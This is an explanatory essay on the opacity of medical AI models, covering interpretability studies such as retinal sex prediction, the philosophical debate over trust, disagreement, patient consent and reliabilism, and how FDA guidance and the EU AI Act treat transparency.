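The pathologists had learned to use a sign found by a machine, and it gave them information about patients that the stage did not. It is less certain that they had learned the network's own concept. The groups came from a different network, and although they explained most of the variation in the survival network's scores, that does not show how the survival network computed them. A removal test like the one on prostate biopsies would be better evidence.

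### Telling sex from the back of the eye

Photographs of the retina pose a harder problem, because nobody knew what to look for. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported that a network could tell men's retinas from women's, which eye specialists had not known was possible. Given one photograph of each, it could tell which was which 97% of the time. This has no clinical use, since a doctor can look up a patient's sex, but it is a good test case because the network's answers can always be checked against the records.

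Parsa Delavari and colleagues (2023) trained their own network on the task and studied heatmaps of the areas it relied on. The heatmaps suggested 14 possible differences between male and female eyes. The team measured these in two new sets of photographs. Nine held up in the first set and five in the second. In men, the blood vessels were longer, had more branches and junctions, and covered more of one quarter of the retina. The area around the optic nerve was also darker.

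They taught these signs to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the training, the ophthalmologists had done no better than chance or non-experts. Afterwards they improved significantly, with a very large effect size of 2.63. An effect size is the gain relative to the spread of scores, so a group whose scores are close together can show a large effect and still be far less accurate than the best networks.

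The nine failed guesses are as informative as the five that survived. If the team had stopped at the heatmaps, it would have taught the ophthalmologists several differences that it could not confirm. The five surviving guesses describe real differences between eyes, but the network may also have used others.

Mathematicians have taken the same approach further. Duede describes a network that predicted one property of a knot from its geometry with 78% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance. The mathematicians used the network's gradients to identify three geometric quantities, from which they devised a new concept, the "natural slope", and a conjecture. Mathematicians can prove such a conjecture without trusting the network. Medicine has no equivalent of proof, so researchers have to test whether a new sign predicts outcomes in new patients.

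### Named features still have to be combined

Naming a feature well helps with the mismatch of meaning, but the mismatch of scale may remain. In one biopsy described by Zafeiriou and colleagues, the system assigned 10,473 squares to pattern 5 and 1,530 to pattern 4. With an average of 48 active features per square, there are about 576,000 values. Even if every feature had a name, reading them at one value a second would take nearly a week.

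The last step of the calculation is easy to follow. The system puts the pattern that covers the most tissue first and the highest remaining pattern second, much as a pathologist does, so this biopsy scores 5 + 4. The step from features to patterns, however, uses five deep networks that combine neighbouring squares. A pathologist can see that cribriform features were active and can test what happens without them, but cannot follow how the networks weighted them relative to everything else.

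Some concepts also reduce scale. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who pointed out that someone reading through a record of every molecule in a glass of water would not learn its temperature or turbulence. Temperature makes the water manageable because one number summarizes a vast number of movements. The fat feature similarly reduces a patient's slides to one of four grades. A list of thousands of narrow features doesn't reduce scale in this way, even if each feature is correctly named.

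A medical model may have no summary short enough to fit on a page. Twenty yes-or-no findings can combine in 1,048,576 ways, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible rules for sorting patients into high and low risk. A page of 3,000 characters allows at most about 2^24,000 different texts, so nearly all of these rules cannot be written on one page in any notation. If a model followed a rule too long for a page, its mismatch with human cognition would be permanent, however many of its parts researchers had named.

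But training does not pick rules at random, and real diseases may follow much simpler rules. On the pneumonia data, a model made mostly of single curves did at least as well as one made of hundreds of trees. Nobody has shown whether the mole classifier needs anything close to its four billion multiplications. Even if the opacity of its training is irreducible, as Stein and Raidl think possible, researchers could still find a short account of the finished network.

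*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* points out that developers may retrain a system every few weeks or months, so a new version can arrive before anyone has fully reviewed the old one. Separately trained autoencoders can find different features, so some features may have to be named again after each retraining. The names proved fairly durable in the prostate study, where five of the six structures were about equally easy to find in seven separate training runs. Pathologists who have learned to see tumour cells next to fat don't have this problem, since they can keep using the sign when the hospital changes its software.

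## Does medicine need to understand how a model reasons?

Doctors already have to decide whether to act on model outputs that nobody can explain, before anyone knows which models will become easier to follow. Philosophers disagree about whether a doctor who acts on such an output fails the patient or simply uses the best tool available.

### From the mismatch to the patient's trust

Hatherley argues that the harm begins when the mismatch prevents doctors from examining how a model reached its output, so they cannot test the output against their own knowledge. A doctor who relies on it anyway will often be unable to tell a patient why their risk is high or why one treatment should work better than another. Patients who get no answer may then doubt the doctor's competence or stop relying on their advice.

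Hatherley's claim that doctors cannot test outputs is too strong for models that use a few named findings. Suppose a doctor thinks the 71-year-old pneumonia patient is breathing fast because of a panic attack. Even with an opaque tree ensemble, the doctor can enter a normal breathing rate and see how far the predicted risk falls. Mangalam and Kiyono (2026), in *Stop comparing spells*, call a model "interrogable" if people can probe it this way, whether or not they can read it. Hatherley's claim is more plausible for models that interpret X-rays, which are harder to probe.

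Mangalam and Kiyono also show why a doctor might need to know the reason for an output. In their example, a sepsis model flags a patient who looks stable. The same risk score could result from an early change in the patient's vital signs, in which case the doctor should act, or merely from a list of medicines that resembles those of past sepsis patients.

The evidence that opacity damages trust is weaker. Hatherley cites studies in which patients thought less of doctors who used decision-support software. Because these studies compare doctors who use software with doctors who don't, they cannot show that opacity is the cause. But Hatherley and colleagues cite a study of citizens' juries in which participants were less likely to put interpretability above accuracy in healthcare than in other settings.

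Hatherley's *Limits of trust in medical AI*, first published in 2020, raises a separate worry. Relying on someone means predicting what they will do, while trusting them, on some accounts, involves goodwill or a judgement about what they ought to do. An AI system has no goodwill, so patients can rely on it but not trust it in this sense. The same is true of a readable score such as CURB-65, so making a model readable would not resolve the worry. Patients can still trust a doctor who uses either tool and is honest about its limits.

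### When the doctor and the model disagree

Grote and Philipp Berens consider a doctor who has already reached a different diagnosis from a model's. Suppose a dermatologist is 80% confident that a rash is psoriasis, and a model classifies it as eczema with 80% confidence. If a colleague disagreed, the two doctors could compare reasons, and one might point out a sign that the other had missed. The model's output includes no reasons, and its 80% may mean something different from the dermatologist's, because deep networks are often overconfident. The dermatologist can keep the original diagnosis or defer to the model, but has no good way to combine the two judgments.

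Some philosophers think people should become less confident when an equally competent judge disagrees with them, while others think they may stand by their own judgement. Grote and Berens worry that in practice fear of blame will lead clinicians to defer to the model. A dermatologist who wrongly overrules an accurate model will seem to have ignored evidence, whereas one who follows it when it is wrong has an excuse.

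A hospital can reduce this problem by keeping a record of disagreements between the model and its dermatologists, even if nobody understands how the model reasons. If the model was right in 120 of the last 200 disagreements, the dermatologists in 60 and neither in 20, deferring to the model is a sensible default. A dermatologist has good reason to depart from that default when they know something the model could not have used, such as that the patient started a new drug last week, if medicines are not among the input features. The dermatologist can check this with a list of the input features, which a vendor can disclose for any type of model. But when both had the same information, the mismatch prevents the dermatologist from finding out which of them misread it.

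### Can the patient make an informed decision?

In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch assume that models will eventually outperform doctors. A doctor would then normally be obliged to follow the model, just as a general practitioner should accept a specialist's reading of a scan. Bjerring and Busch argue that this would conflict with patient-centred medicine, in which doctor and patient share information and decide together.

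Bjerring and Busch imagine a patient called Mary. A network that uses hundreds of variables puts her risk of an aggressive breast cancer at 92%. No researcher can explain the correlations behind the figure, so her doctor cannot tell her why it is so high. In another version, the network ranks removal of both breasts well above the treatment Mary would prefer. The doctor can describe the side effects of each option but not why Mary's choice ranked so low. Bjerring and Busch conclude that she cannot make an informed decision, though they accept that many real systems will be less opaque.

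Mary's question could mean two things. If she wants to know what in her body makes cancer likely, she might not learn this even from a readable model, since it may record only associations. If she wants to know what the model relied on, the mismatch keeps her from finding out. That answer could matter a great deal, because she might notice that the estimate depends on a mistake in her records.

If researchers have checked the model's estimates against outcomes, the doctor may still be able to tell Mary that about 92 of every 100 women with this score later developed the cancer. That helps Mary decide how seriously to take the figure, but she can't tell from it whether her own case is an exception.

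The ranking of treatments also depends on what counts as success. A network trained to predict five-year survival will rank treatments by survival, even if Mary cares more about avoiding major surgery. Hatherley argues that doctors should tell patients about the values built into such recommendations. A vendor can state which outcome the network predicts even if nobody can follow its calculations.

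### Aspirin, lithium and dopamine

Alex John London thinks critics hold models to a standard that medicine does not meet. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism remains uncertain. The cardiologist Eric Topol adds electroconvulsive therapy, which is highly effective against severe depression, though nobody knows why. London argues that if doctors may use such treatments because they work, they may use an opaque model for the same reason.

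Explanations can also mislead doctors. *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of dopamine. Doctors used to give it to prevent kidney injury because it makes the kidneys produce more urine, until randomised trials linked it to more kidney injury and more deaths. Nor does a treatment need an explanation to work. Citrus fruit probably saved thousands of sailors from scurvy before anybody knew why it worked, and a ship's doctor who insisted on an explanation would have withheld it.

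Bjerring and Busch reply that doctors usually know something useful even about an unexplained drug, such as who took part in its trials and how they fared. They argue that there may be no comparable information about an opaque model that anyone can understand. But a vendor can report who was in the test group and how often the model was right, so their reply is a better argument for good testing than against opacity.

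Another reply, which Pierce and colleagues quote, is that aspirin works in the same way from year to year, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new data. A hospital can avoid this by freezing the model, but a frozen model can still become less accurate as the hospital's patients and scanners change.

*What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2026) improves London's analogy by comparing how researchers test drugs with how they test models. Drug trials establish the dose, the kind of patient and the outcome for which a drug works, and doctors use this information to judge whether a new patient is similar enough to those in the trial. Ratti and Zuchowski want an equivalent record for each model, covering the conditions under which developers built it, its measured performance and its intended uses.

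Many medical models would not meet that standard. Mangalam and Kiyono cite analyses showing that the FDA has authorised many devices based on past records from a single site. Such records can show that a model is accurate, but not that patients do better when doctors use it. Hatherley and colleagues quote Grote's point that researchers "cannot causally infer" better outcomes from better diagnostic accuracy.

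Part of the gap comes from how doctors respond to algorithms. Hatherley and colleagues cite research on *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well. This tendency is more common among experts, people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and people who find it opaque.

In the earlier example, the opaque model finds 90 of every 100 cancers and the readable one finds 87. If doctors act on 80% of the opaque model's correct alerts and 90% of the readable model's, 72 patients benefit from the first and about 78 from the second. If doctors act on both equally often, more patients benefit from the opaque model. These percentages are invented, and experiments with explanation tools have given mixed results, so a hospital cannot assume either pattern. A trial comparing patients' outcomes could show which of two particular models helps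 patients more. Hatherley and colleagues accept that opaque models could bring substantial benefits and reject only a blanket preference for accuracy.

### Is reliability enough?

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defend opaque models with a theory of justified belief. People are justified in believing what they see in good light because eyesight is usually right in those conditions, even though few people could explain how vision works. In the same way, a doctor can be justified in believing a model's output if the process that produced it is reliable. Durán calls this *computational reliabilism*. The full title of *Beyond transparency* (2025) describes it as an "externalist" theory, meaning that a belief can be justified by something the believer cannot inspect.

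The evidence for reliability can include checks on the software, tests with varied inputs, a record of past successes and failures, and the judgement of experts. None of it requires anyone to follow the model's calculation. Durán and Jongsma also point out that if a second algorithm is used to explain the first, doctors then need a reason to believe the second one.

According to a summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, doctors still have to interpret a reliable model's recommendations using knowledge of the patient's situation, rather than simply obey them.

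A model can be reliable overall but unreliable for a particular patient. Suppose a sepsis model is right for 95% of all patients but for only 70% of those who take beta-blockers, which slow the heart. If one patient in 20 takes them, the model is right for about 96% of the others, and the problem doesn't show in the overall figure. Researchers who thought to test the model separately on patients taking beta-blockers would find the problem without understanding the model. With a readable model, however, they would have known to test this group because they would have seen a large weight on heart rate.

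Ratti and Zuchowski describe a similar problem that develops over time. A model that learned to recognise Covid-19 partly from loss of smell could become less accurate as the virus mutated and the symptom became rarer. Staff can anticipate this only if they know the model uses the symptom. A model's reliability in tests therefore justifies relying on it in similar conditions, but the cognitive mismatch makes it harder to know which differences in conditions matter.

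### Are doctors any more transparent?

John Zerilli and colleagues suspect that critics hold models to a higher standard than they hold people. They point out that people are often mistaken about their own motives and make up reasons after the fact.

Ibrahim and Hudson reply that human decisions, however imperfect, can still be questioned. After something goes wrong, colleagues can ask the doctor what they noticed, what they ruled out and what else was happening on the ward. The answers may be incomplete or self-serving, but colleagues can compare them with the patient's notes.

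Hatherley and colleagues draw a distinction that strengthens this reply. An *explanation* describes why someone reached a judgement, while a *justification* gives reasons to think the judgement is a good one. A dermatologist who cites a mole's irregular border gives a justification that colleagues can check, even if something else prompted the diagnosis. A classifier that outputs 91% gives no such reason. Its track record justifies taking the figure seriously, but provides no information specific to that mole.

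### Accuracy now, explanation later

Pierce and colleagues take a middle position. They argue that accuracy is usually enough to justify using a model for today's patient, as long as no more accurate tool is available. A doctor in a busy intensive care unit has no time to work out the biology behind every recommendation. Research into causes helps future patients, because a model based only on associations can fail when circumstances change, such as when a hospital buys a different X-ray machine. The dopamine trials showed that such research does not replace testing.

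The pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk is a problem for this division. It was accurate on past records but dangerous as a guide to treatment, and researchers noticed the danger because they could read the asthma pattern. Understanding a model can therefore protect today's patients too. Accuracy alone justifies using a model only if researchers have measured it for the decision the model will guide.

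Pierce and colleagues also ask for *semantic transparency*, which means that every term a system uses has a clear and stable definition. Their example is acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that ranges from mild to fatal. A review of models that predict the condition found 44 different definitions of it. Most of the models were described as using the standard international definition, but they relied on different interpretations of it. Most of these interpretations left out urine output, which Pierce and colleagues call the most powerful predictor of how patients with the condition will fare.

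Even models that include urine output can disagree. One reading of the definition requires less than 6 ml of urine per kilogram of body weight over 12 hours, while another requires a low output in each of those hours. An 80-kg patient who passes 30 ml an hour for 11 hours and 60 ml in the remaining hour, a total of 390 ml, meets the first requirement but not the second.

| How the software applies the definition | Limit | Kidney injury? |
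|---|---|---|
| Total over 12 hours, actual weight of 80 kg | 480 ml | Yes |
| Every hour separately, actual weight of 80 kg | 40 ml an hour | No |
| Total over 12 hours, "ideal" weight of 60 kg | 360 ml | No |

A doctor who sees "30% risk of acute kidney injury" needs to know which of these events the model predicts. The problem is just as serious with a logistic regression as with a deep network, and publishing the exact definition solves it for both. Semantic transparency therefore does not reduce the mismatch of meaning, which concerns what happens between a model's inputs and outputs rather than what they are called.

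### What the US test asks

American law excludes some clinical software from the definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains the four conditions that the software must meet:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or sensors, or patterns in such signals.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
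- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It allows the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

Software that fails the test is still legal, but it remains a device under FDA oversight. Mangalam and Kiyono note that a diagnostic algorithm can get clearance without being interpretable. The mole classifier fails because it analyses an image, so the FDA does not need to ask whether a doctor could independently review its reasoning. A pneumonia model that uses age and routine vital signs could meet the condition on images and signals, and the FDA would then need to ask that question.

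According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that developers state the intended use, patient population and required inputs, and describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. These disclosures reduce concealment, and the plain language helps readers without technical training. But a developer could provide all of this for an ensemble of 500 trees, and doctors still couldn't follow how it reached any one prediction. Whether the test addresses the mismatch therefore depends on how strictly the FDA interprets "basis".

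The National Law Review reports that the FDA will also consider how urgent the decision is and how far the software automates it. This makes it harder for opaque software to pass in an emergency department, where nobody has time to trace hundreds of decision trees. Software that fails is regulated as a device, but the model may remain as opaque as before.

### What the EU AI Act asks

Three articles of the EU's AI Act relate to opacity. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to come with instructions that cover accuracy and known limitations. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its capacities and limits, guard against relying on it too much, and override it. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear and meaningful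 explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026. The changes took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The high-risk requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

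The difference between the two groups matters to patients because Article 86 covers only uses listed in Annex III. The list includes emergency triage systems, but most diagnostic software comes under the Act as a medical device. So a patient whom triage software wrongly rated as low-risk could ask for an explanation under Article 86, but a patient whose mole the classifier misjudged generally could not.

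The triage patient might learn only that the software gave a low rating, that staff therefore saw other people first, and that no senior doctor reviewed the rating. That would explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but not why the rating was low. The article does not say whether that would be enough.

| Rule | Intentional concealment | Technical illiteracy | Cognitive mismatch |
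|---|---|---|---|
| US test of independent review | Reduces it, through information on inputs, patients and validation | Reduces it, through plain language | Can lead to FDA oversight, but does not require a readable model |
| EU Articles 13 and 14 | Reduce it for the hospital, without making the code public | Reduce it, through instructions and capable overseers | Require an output that staff can interpret, which may not mean a calculation they can follow |
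| EU Article 86 | Reduces it for patients in listed uses | Reduces it, because the explanation must be clear | Uncertain |

Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that a high-risk system already on the market when the European requirements start to apply has to meet them only if its design later changes substantially, and that the amending regulation does not define a substantial change. A hospital that buys an opaque diagnostic system before August 2028 could therefore keep using it without the new duties as long as its design stays much the same.
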